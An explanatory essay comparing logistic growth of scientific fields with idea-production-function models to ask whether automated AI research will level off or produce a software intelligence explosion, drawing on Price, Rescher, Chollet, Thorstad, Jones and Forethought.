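# Would AI-automated research level off the way scientific fields do?

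## How fields grow and what automating AI research means

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing artificial intelligence systems. People did nearly all of it until a few years ago, but AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at leading companies. Researchers disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress. Some expect AI research to level off, as many scientific fields have after a period of fast growth. Others expect it to accelerate, because each better AI system is also better at research. Still others expect a speed-up that lasts only until computing power or some other input runs short.

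Two equations underlie much of this disagreement. The logistic equation came from the study of populations, and bibliometrics researchers, who measure science through its publications, authors and citations, borrowed it to describe how fields grow. The idea production function comes from growth economics. Both can describe a field that is slowing down, but only the logistic equation has a level at which growth must stop.

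### The logistic equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic equation in the 1830s for populations that press against their food supply. For a scientific field it becomes:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of papers the field has produced so far, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the rate at which new papers appear. The constant g is the growth rate the field would have if nothing limited its size. K is the ceiling, the total number of papers that the field approaches but cannot pass. Ecologists call it the carrying capacity.

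On its own, gN gives exponential growth, because more papers lead more people to read them, join the field and write others. The bracket slows that growth. It equals the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, so it is close to 1 in a young field, one half at the midpoint and close to 0 near the end. The product expands to gN − gN²/K. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes this form as an exponential with an extra term for something like overcrowding, which starts very small and eventually dominates.

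Suppose a field has a ceiling of 100,000 papers, starts with 1,000, and at first grows by 20% a year, compounded continuously. Under logistic growth, the number of papers after t years is N = 100,000 / (1 + 99e^(−0.2t)), where 99 is the ratio of unwritten to written papers at the start. The field reaches half its ceiling when 99e^(−0.2t) equals 1, which happens after ln 99 / 0.2, or about 23 years. Output peaks then, at 5,000 new papers a year.

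| Year | Papers so far | New papers per year | Growth rate | Papers so far if there were no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 198 | 19.8% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 6,900 | 1,290 | 18.6% | 7,400 |
| 20 | 35,500 | 4,580 | 12.9% | 54,600 |
| 23 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10.0% | 99,500 |
| 30 | 80,300 | 3,160 | 3.9% | 403,000 |
| 40 | 96,800 | 620 | 0.6% | 2,980,000 |

After ten years, the ceiling has lowered the total by only about 6% compared with unlimited growth, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could hide. The height of the ceiling also has little effect on when growth slows. Doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 papers would delay the point of fastest growth by only three and a half years.

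The table has two counts of papers, which people often confuse. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) gives the example of a field that had 1,000 publications up to a given year and adds 100 in that year, so its cumulative count is 1,100 and its yearly count is 100. When the cumulative count follows a logistic curve, the yearly count follows a bell shape, rising to a peak at the midpoint and then falling towards zero. By year 30 in the earlier example, the yearly count has dropped by more than a third from its peak, while the cumulative count is still almost 20,000 papers below its ceiling. If a field publishes the same number of papers every year, its yearly count is flat, but its cumulative count rises in a straight line with no sign of a ceiling.

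The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in 1963 that science would grow exponentially at first and then approach an upper limit. Bornmann and his co-authors find this more plausible than endless exponential growth, since the people and capital available for research are limited. More people or money would raise that kind of ceiling. But there could also be a ceiling because there is only so much to discover about a subject, in which case adding researchers would only make the field reach it sooner. The equation uses a single K for both kinds of ceiling, so a good fit to the data cannot show which kind applies.

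### The idea production function

The logistic equation contains no researchers. The American economist Charles Jones put them at the centre of a model that he published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The economic implications depend mostly on the two exponents.

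The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the number of discoveries made in a year. But some researchers pursue the same result at the same time or spend time coordinating with one another, so λ is probably below 1. With a λ of 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

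The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one more difficult. Discoveries also help later researchers, though, by giving them better tools and theories to start from (the "standing on shoulders" effect), and β is what remains after setting one effect against the other. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role easier to see:

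growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

Whenever β is above 0, a fixed research staff produces a falling growth rate as A rises. This does not require researchers to get worse in absolute terms. If β lies between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to the stock every year than the year before, only not enough more to keep up with the size of the stock. Above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too, and this is the case for which Jones uses the fishing pond. (Jones writes φ for 1 − β, so a φ below zero in *Growth and Ideas* is the same thing as a β above 1.)

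The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same ratio and treats it as central to the model's long-run behaviour. r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort grows at a steady percentage rate. If the number of researchers rises by n per cent a year, the growth rate of A eventually settles at r times n per cent a year. In Ord's paper, r instead stands for 1 + λ − β.

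As an invented example, let λ be 0.8 and β be 1.6, so that r is 0.5. Each doubling of A then cuts the growth rate to about a third of what it was, so the field needs four times as many researchers per doubling to hold the rate steady. If its workforce grows by 4% a year, its technology eventually grows by 2% a year, and this can continue as long as the workforce keeps growing.

### Saturation and diminishing returns

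Saturation is growth that slows because it is near a fixed ceiling, as in the logistic curve. With diminishing returns, each further gain takes more effort than the last, but there is no level at which the gains must stop. Jones's model with β above 0 is an example.

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the research staff never grows and technology starts out improving at 20% a year, the same initial pace as in the logistic field. The first doubling of A takes about 6 years, the next 19, the next 58 and the one after that 177. The doublings never stop, though the third is so slow that someone living through it might well call the field finished. Hiring more researchers would bring the next doubling forward. The logistic field gets through its early doublings much faster but then runs out of them. Six doublings take it from 1,000 papers to 64,000, and a seventh would take it to 128,000,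 which is above its ceiling.

Jones's model and the logistic equation can be hard to tell apart over a few decades, because the growth rate falls in both. They differ in how they respond to extra effort. In Jones's model, a larger L always raises the rate of discovery. In the logistic equation, extra effort can at most increase g, which brings the field to the same K sooner, unless K itself depends on the number of people and the amount of money.

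Jones's model of technology has no upper limit. He defends this with a combinatorial argument that draws on earlier work by the economists Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman. Twenty objects, such as the steps in assembling a computer chip, can be arranged in more than 10^18 different orders, and trying one order every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. Jones also passes on a reply attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who wondered how many of these combinations are like chicken ice cream. The number of possible ideas is little guide to how many are good. Ord expects any real growth process to meet some limit eventually, but holds that a growth equation can still be useful if it fits well over a large range before that point. The slowdown that Jones's equation describes therefore has some cause other than a ceiling, though technology may still have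 one.

### Papers, researchers and what a field can do

Discussions of a field's "growth" often conflate how much it publishes, how many people work in it, and what it can do. Bibliometric studies mostly count publications. Bornmann and his co-authors mention the number of researchers as an alternative measure, but defend counting publications, arguing that they are the main product of most disciplines. Jones's model has variables for the workforce (L) and the state of the art (A), but none for publications.

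Applications of a technology can keep growing after research papers on it decline, as the example of organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), used in many phone screens, suggests. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, counted between 8,000 and 9,000 papers with OLED terms in their titles and about 20,000 patents. They modelled the cumulative number of papers as a logistic curve. Yearly papers took off around 1990, peaked and began to fall. Yearly patents took off about five years later and levelled out near their maximum, so the total number of patents was still rising steadily while yearly papers declined. They report much the same pattern for several other fields, including giant magnetoresistance, an effect used in hard disks. The fit is loose (they call it reasonable "at least in terms of general trends"), and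 yearly counts in most fields fall somewhat faster after the peak than they rose before it, which a symmetric logistic curve cannot reproduce. Patents are also only a rough measure of what a technology can do. Even so, someone looking only at the papers would have concluded that OLEDs were fading just as patenting reached its height.

For AI, a common choice for A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text, which means training time halved roughly every nine months. An AI system's capability also depends on how much computing power its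 developer uses to train it, so capability could rise even without better algorithms.

Publications are a particularly poor guide here because companies keep much of their best work to themselves. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records the company's reason, which was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Such findings contribute to A but don't add to a count of papers.

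### What it means to automate AI research

"Automating AI research" covers a wide range of work, some of it not new. Ord's examples begin in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. In another example, from 2022, researchers used AI to discover a faster way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. In both cases, people picked one narrow problem and built a system to solve it.

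General-purpose assistance came later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages of its use at the company. From 2023, employees asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the output into their files. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files on their own. By mid-2026, agents were also running the code and handing hours of work to other agents. The last stage, which the company has not reached, would be a system that designs and trains its own successor.

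Anthropic divides the work of AI development into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training runs) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next). Both involve different levels of responsibility. A junior employee fixes a fault that somebody else has described, a more experienced one works out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. A company could automate nearly all of the junior and mid-level work and still depend on people for the senior decisions. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed and ran every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

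Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish what AI could do from what companies let it do. They call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. People might still do the work after that, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. They also distinguish automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing power. Full automation would add AI labour to the L in Jones's equation, but acceleration would still depend on the returns to research and on the other inputs.

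In late 2026 the leading companies are somewhere in the middle of this range. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose most of the problems and judged which results to trust. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

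## The case that AI research will level off as fields do

People who expect AI research to level off argue from what happened in other sciences. In the oldest version of the argument, growth slows because science runs out of people and money. In later versions, growth slows because discoveries become harder to make, however many researchers look for them. Automation could supply the missing labour, but it would not by itself make discoveries easier.

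### Price and the supply of scientists

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, counted papers in physics and in the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. The total number of physics papers grew exponentially between the world wars, with very little deviation. The total number of algebra papers doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew linearly. Price attributed the change to the recruitment of new researchers, which is proportional to a subject's activity while the subject is at the research front, but slows and stops once the front moves on. The remaining researchers then publish a roughly constant number of papers a year, and in some fields output eventually falls towards zero.

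He later applied the same kind of reasoning to science as a whole. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965), he reported that the numbers of scientific papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost 300 years, growing nearly a millionfold. He explained the steady rate through citations. An average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper contains about twelve, so every twelve existing papers lead to one new paper a year, which is annual growth of about 8%. This mechanism doesn't weaken as the literature grows, so any limit has to come from outside it.

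Price thought the size of the population would limit the growth of science. He wrote in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* that science had already grown by five powers of ten, and that two more would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", a line Pendlebury quotes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. A reviewer of Price's book in The New York Review of Books noted that the United States would reach that absurdity within a century. Scientific workers already made up about 2% of its labour force, so fewer than six doublings would include everybody.

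Price thought the slowdown had begun around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe. He calculated that growth takes about three doubling periods to go from unrestricted to saturated, however high the ceiling is. (On a logistic curve, that is roughly the rise from a quarter of the ceiling to three-quarters.) He therefore expected the old pattern of growth to break down in those countries within 30 to 45 years, though growth in developing countries could keep the world total rising at its usual rate.

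Every half century, in Price's description, science had become about ten times larger, "donned a new set of clothes" and started growing again. He suspected that this adolescence was over, but he did not think science had to stagnate. In their foreword to the 1986 edition of his book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield stress his view that saturation would call for "new and exciting tactics for science".

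### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that important findings grow far more slowly than the literature that contains them. He counts a new result as important only if it is large relative to what a field already knows, so the bar rises as the field grows. Adding up these proportional gains gives a logarithm:

F = c log Q

Here Q is everything the field has produced, F is its stock of first-rate findings, and c is a constant. If 1,000 papers contain 3 units of important knowledge, 10,000 contain 4 and a million contain 6. The main consequence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*, is that knowledge grows linearly when information grows exponentially. If a field instead publishes the same number of papers every year, first-rate findings arrive half as often each time its literature doubles.

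In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) describes science as a search through temperatures, pressures, energies and other physical quantities, in which researchers have to move further and further from familiar conditions. Each generation of instruments opens up part of this space. Once researchers have made the major discoveries within its reach, more work with the same equipment yields little, which Rescher calls "discovery saturation". Progress resumes with the next generation of instruments, and each generation costs more than the last. Rescher sees no absolute limit to discovery, so his account implies a series of plateaus.

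The evidence for the logarithm is mixed. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It held up except in the early phases of both disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, four times the work gives twice the findings, so if work grows exponentially, progress still grows exponentially at half the rate. Which law applies could therefore matter a great deal for a field as young as AI. Wagner-Döbler also found that returns fluctuated strongly, and that the output of new formulas, theorems and axioms showed constant or increasing returns.

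Rescher's measure of importance also has a problem, because it relies partly on how often other researchers use or cite a result. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether a tool with one irreplaceable use is less important than an interchangeable one that is used more often.

### Chollet's linear progress

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library for neural networks, similarly argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. He judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. He dismissed counts of patents and papers as measures of progress because they mostly reflect how many people work in a field.

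To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each took the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make with that effort. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that science gets exponentially harder, and that faster discovery and growing resources only just make up for it. He says he chose random values because he had no data.

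Chollet's simulation supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. In an exponential decline, each researcher's contribution would be smaller than the previous one's by the same percentage, but his figures fall by 61% and then by 21%. If researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, total impact in the simulation grows roughly with the square root of total effort. That rule gives 816, 338 and 260 points for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's averages, and it holds until researchers have made the discoveries that account for about two-thirds of the field's impact.

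Chollet then replaced the human researchers with an AI that studies AI and builds each finding into itself. He assumed that each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, and that the AI's speed depends on the total value of its discoveries so far. A sum such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 never exceeds 2, no matter how many terms are added, so the AI's speed levels off. Its rate of progress then falls towards zero because each discovery is still worth less than the last. Exponentially growing computing power could keep progress linear.

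This result depends heavily on the exponential decline. Under the square-root rule from Chollet's own simulation, an AI whose speed rose in proportion to its findings would advance at a steady pace without extra computing power until the field began to run out of discoveries. Chollet acknowledges that new paradigms can enlarge the stock of discoveries, as the transistor did, but he expects paradigms to get harder to find in the same way.

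In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet offers some evidence for the historical claim. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings showed no upward trend in any of the disciplines. Chollet treats science as the nearest existing thing to a self-improving AI, since it produces the computers and instruments that speed up later science, yet its progress has not exploded. In a 2017 essay that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that self-improving systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (sigmoidal means S-shaped).

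### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) applies the argument to AI. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that research can speed up for a while, but he doubts that rapid growth would last long enough. He compares it with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth to an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

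Much of his case rests on falling research productivity. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He also cites Bloom and his co-authors, who found that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold.

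Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI researchers might escape this decline. He concedes that it happens partly because people struggle to master a growing stock of knowledge, which AI systems handle well. But easy discoveries also run out, which he calls "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a slow decline adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round took 10% more effort than the one before, the fiftieth would take more than a hundred times the effort of the first.

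He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players' strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chollet's argument also depends on the scale. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly.

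### From other fields to AI research

Applied to automated AI research, the argument has three steps, each of which has its own opponents.

1. *Scientific fields differ in subject but share a pattern of growth, which is fast at first, then slower, then flat.* Economists who use Jones's model would deny that fields must become flat, because diminishing returns can slow a field indefinitely without stopping it. Price's algebra papers are awkward for this step as well, since their total kept rising in a straight line for decades. Whether logistic curves fit other fields any better is a statistical question.

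2. *AI research is a field, so it will follow the same pattern.* Those who expect an explosion deny this, because AI research can improve its own researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chollet would answer that science has always had feedback of this kind. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the author would rather ask how far a system's power rises with more resources and further optimisation, which the history of human science may not settle.

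3. *AI systems add research effort, and more effort brings the flat part sooner.* People who expect computing power to be the bottleneck deny that extra AI labour adds much effort, since experiments still need hardware. Economists who follow Jones would accept the extra effort but deny that there is a fixed endpoint for it to bring closer.

The second step is an analogy, so it is only as strong as the reason for thinking that whatever slowed other fields also applies to AI.

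### If the shortage was of people

Price's reason looks weak for AI-automated research. He based his ceiling on the number of people who could become scientists and the money available to support them. A company can run many copies of an AI system without recruiting or educating anyone, so having more researchers than people would no longer be absurd. His explanation for the algebra papers is also weaker, because a company could assign AI systems to a subject that had stopped attracting newcomers. Money would still matter, since the copies need computers to run on.

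The best reply is that Rescher's and Chollet's arguments don't depend on a shortage of people. In Rescher's account, a larger staff with the same instruments soon runs out of major findings. In Chollet's, self-improving AI stagnates even though it uses no human staff. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, makes a similar point with a simple equation. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post leaves open whether designing better machines has such poor returns.

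This reply preserves the argument for a slowdown but leaves little support for a ceiling. Rescher denies that discovery has an absolute limit, and Thorstad's evidence is about the rising effort that discoveries require. Chollet's model does have a limit, because its stock of discoveries is finite, but new paradigms can raise that limit. The case then rests mainly on diminishing returns, under which the pace of progress depends on how fast research effort grows.

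The human scientific workforce doubled every 10 to 15 years, and AI labour could grow much faster. Under Rescher's law, each doubling of a field's total output adds the same number of first-rate findings. If automation made that output double every year instead of every twelve years, first-rate findings would still accumulate linearly, but twelve times as fast for as long as the doublings continued.

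## The case that automation removes the limit on growth

The arguments for levelling off assume that a field has to get its research staff from elsewhere, by recruiting people or buying computers. People who expect acceleration point out that AI research can produce its own staff. A better algorithm lets the same computers do more research, and some of that research leads to better algorithms.

### Good's argument and its missing number

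In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

As Ord notes, Good's argument implicitly assumes that the process repeats, with each machine building a better one. But machines can keep improving forever and still level off. In Chollet's example of a self-improving AI, speed levels off because the improvements shrink so quickly. Good's argument gives no reason to expect larger improvements.

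Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of the steps as the main open question. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The physicists pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. After each early pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. After the final pull, of twelve inches, it doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. After that pull, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average. If the average had been below 1, the number would have levelled off again. Yudkowsky claims only that a feedback loop can have this kind of threshold and that a small change near it can matter a great deal, not that intelligence behaves like uranium.

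### How discoveries enlarge the workforce

Economists can use Jones's equation to locate such a threshold for AI research. In a human field, the number of researchers, L, is an outside input. A discovery in physics may help physicists work faster, but it doesn't create more physicists. Technology does support a larger population in the long run, and Jones relied on this in 1995 to explain how technology could keep growing exponentially. But this effect is slow, because children take decades to become researchers.

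If AI systems do all the research, the workforce is instead:

L = CA

C is the computing power a company devotes to research, and A is the research labour that each unit of computing power supplies. If the company can run a million AI researchers and then halves the computing power each one needs, it can run two million on the same machines. Ord traces this step to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, who used it in 1985, and Hans Moravec.

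Automated AI research could start with a large workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current systems, which may not be true at first.

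Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed human staff, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. Automation adds λ to the exponent. On fixed hardware, the growth rate then rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

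### Growth with r above and below 1

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, which is close to Forethought's estimate of the recent pace.

If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If β is 0.75, then r is 0.8 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.15). Each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 10%, so the next takes about 11% longer.

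| Doubling of A | A relative to the start | Length of this doubling, r = 1.2 | Years since the start, r = 1.2 | Length of this doubling, r = 0.8 | Years since the start, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 6.0 months | 0.5 | 6.0 months | 0.5 |
| 5th | 32 | 4.5 months | 2.2 | 9.1 months | 3.1 |
| 10th | about 1,000 | 3.2 months | 3.7 | 15 months | 8.3 |
| 20th | about 1 million | 1.6 months | 5.6 | 43 months | 32 |
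| 30th | about 1 billion | 0.8 months | 6.5 | 122 months | 99 |

With r at 1.2, the doublings get short enough that infinitely many of them fit into about seven and a half years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord isn't sure anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use these models usually believe the equation will stop holding before then. Ord also argues that this kind of growth requires each round of the feedback loop to take less time than the last, which may not be possible.

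With r at 0.8, the growth rate of A falls but never reaches zero, and A still rises by more each year than the year before because 1+λ−β is positive. With the same β and a human staff that never grew, each doubling would take 68% longer than the last, and the tenth would finish after 132 years rather than the 8.3 years it takes with automation.

Neither path is logistic. A field that grows logistically keeps most of its growth rate through the early doublings, loses it over the last two or three, and then can't double again. With r at 0.8, every doubling cuts the growth rate by the same 10%, and with r at 1.2 the growth rate rises. The equation has no ceiling like the logistic curve's K. AI research presumably does have a ceiling, since Forethought expects physical limits to push r down to 0 eventually, but estimating its height would take physics or computer science, because the feedback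 loop doesn't determine it.

### The software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating after AI systems can do all AI research, even if nobody adds hardware. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

They illustrate it with an imaginary field where papers are the unit of progress. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the model reaches its singularity after eight months. Ideas get harder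 to find in both versions, but the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for a doubling grows faster or slower than the workforce, which doubles each time.

The number of papers would be a poor warning sign that progress in this field is fizzling out, because it would grow from one a month to two and then four whether or not that happens.

Progress could be fast by present standards even while slowing down. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The total would be a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year, perhaps similar to a year of recent progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r were 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures assume that λ is 1. Since λ−β equals λ(1−1/r), a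 lower λ would weaken both the acceleration and the slowdown but would not turn one into the other.

Forethought's best guess for r on fixed hardware, roughly 0.5 to 2, allows either outcome. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their estimate depends on r, the initial speed-up from automation, and the distance to the limits of efficiency.

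### Why logarithmic returns don't rule it out

Rescher's law holds that each doubling of a field's total output adds the same number of first-rate findings. Forethought's model is similar. It assumes that easier ideas come first, so a steady stream of findings requires exponentially growing effort. But it also assumes that each finding improves software by some percentage, so the improvements compound.

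Suppose that each finding lets the same hardware run 25% more AI researchers. If doubling total research effort yields four findings, the workforce grows by a factor of 1.25^4, or about 2.4, which exceeds the growth in effort, and r is about 1.3. If it yields only two, the workforce grows by a factor of about 1.6, and r is about 0.64. Both cases obey Rescher's law. In Chollet's model of self-improving AI, by contrast, each discovery adds less to the AI's speed than the one before, so the returns are too small to sustain the loop.

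The dispute is therefore partly about whether discoveries add to research capacity or multiply it. Gains in algorithmic efficiency seem to multiply. If one method halves the computing power a task needs and another halves it again, the task needs a quarter as much. As indirect evidence, Forethought points to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen for several decades by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of total production. It still considers this assumption one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its conclusions.

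### More copies or better researchers

L = CA also assumes that more copies of an AI researcher can substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. The paper distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. A company that improved only efficiency could have millions of AI researchers and still have none that could choose the right problem.

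This objection could support either side. If a good researcher contributes more than many mediocre ones, extra copies of an AI add less than the equation implies, but a more capable AI adds more. Ord calls the standard model a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. His reasoning holds only if AI can already do everything human researchers do, which the standard model assumes.

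A related problem is that efficiency can refer to either running AI or training it. The workforce grows when AI takes less compute to run, but most data on algorithmic efficiency measure the compute used in training. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable system on the same hardware, but doesn't necessarily let it run more copies. Chan and colleagues treat the two kinds of efficiency as equivalent in their calculation and admit that this is questionable.

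### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

Forethought holds hardware fixed to test whether software alone is enough. In practice, AI could also help design chips, and companies could spend revenue from AI on more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, where discoveries and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. They call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising.

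They find two feedback loops that work against diminishing returns. In the technological loop, better software helps researchers design better hardware, which runs more AI researchers, who improve the software. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, so software improvements don't have to outweigh them alone.

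A simplified example shows how little help software progress might need from hardware research. Suppose r is 0.8 for software, which on its own would mean a slowdown, and 5 for hardware, which is close to a historical estimate for AI chips that Forethought cites but warns may be too high. Suppose also that AI does only 5% of hardware research, so that a doubling of AI labour counts as a twentieth of a doubling of hardware research effort. Each doubling of AI labour then adds 0.8 of a doubling to software efficiency and 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, of a doubling to chip performance. AI labour is the product of software efficiency and chip performance, so it eventually gains 1.05 doublings, just above the threshold of one.

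Davidson and his co-authors ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5% automation in the other sectors. It produced a singularity within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent a singularity, as long as automation advances fast enough.

The hardware loop is slower than the software loop, though. A company can use an improved model almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues note that better chips typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. If so, hardware could lower the threshold without speeding up the first few months.

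The economic loop would ease one of Price's two limits, the supply of money, because successful research would help pay for itself. The loop may also be necessary for explosive growth in the wider economy. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth models, find that automating research would speed up such a transformation but may not produce it on its own. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Korinek also co-authored Davidson's later sector model, and the two results are compatible because that model relies on feedback from outside AI research.

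### Whether older fields are the right comparison

Those who expect acceleration can accept the history of publication and discovery that Price, Rescher and Chollet describe. Yudkowsky accepts that exponentially growing investment in science may have produced roughly constant annual progress in many fields. But he objects that people with essentially the same brains did all of this research. They could use their discoveries to build better instruments, but not to enlarge or speed up their brains.

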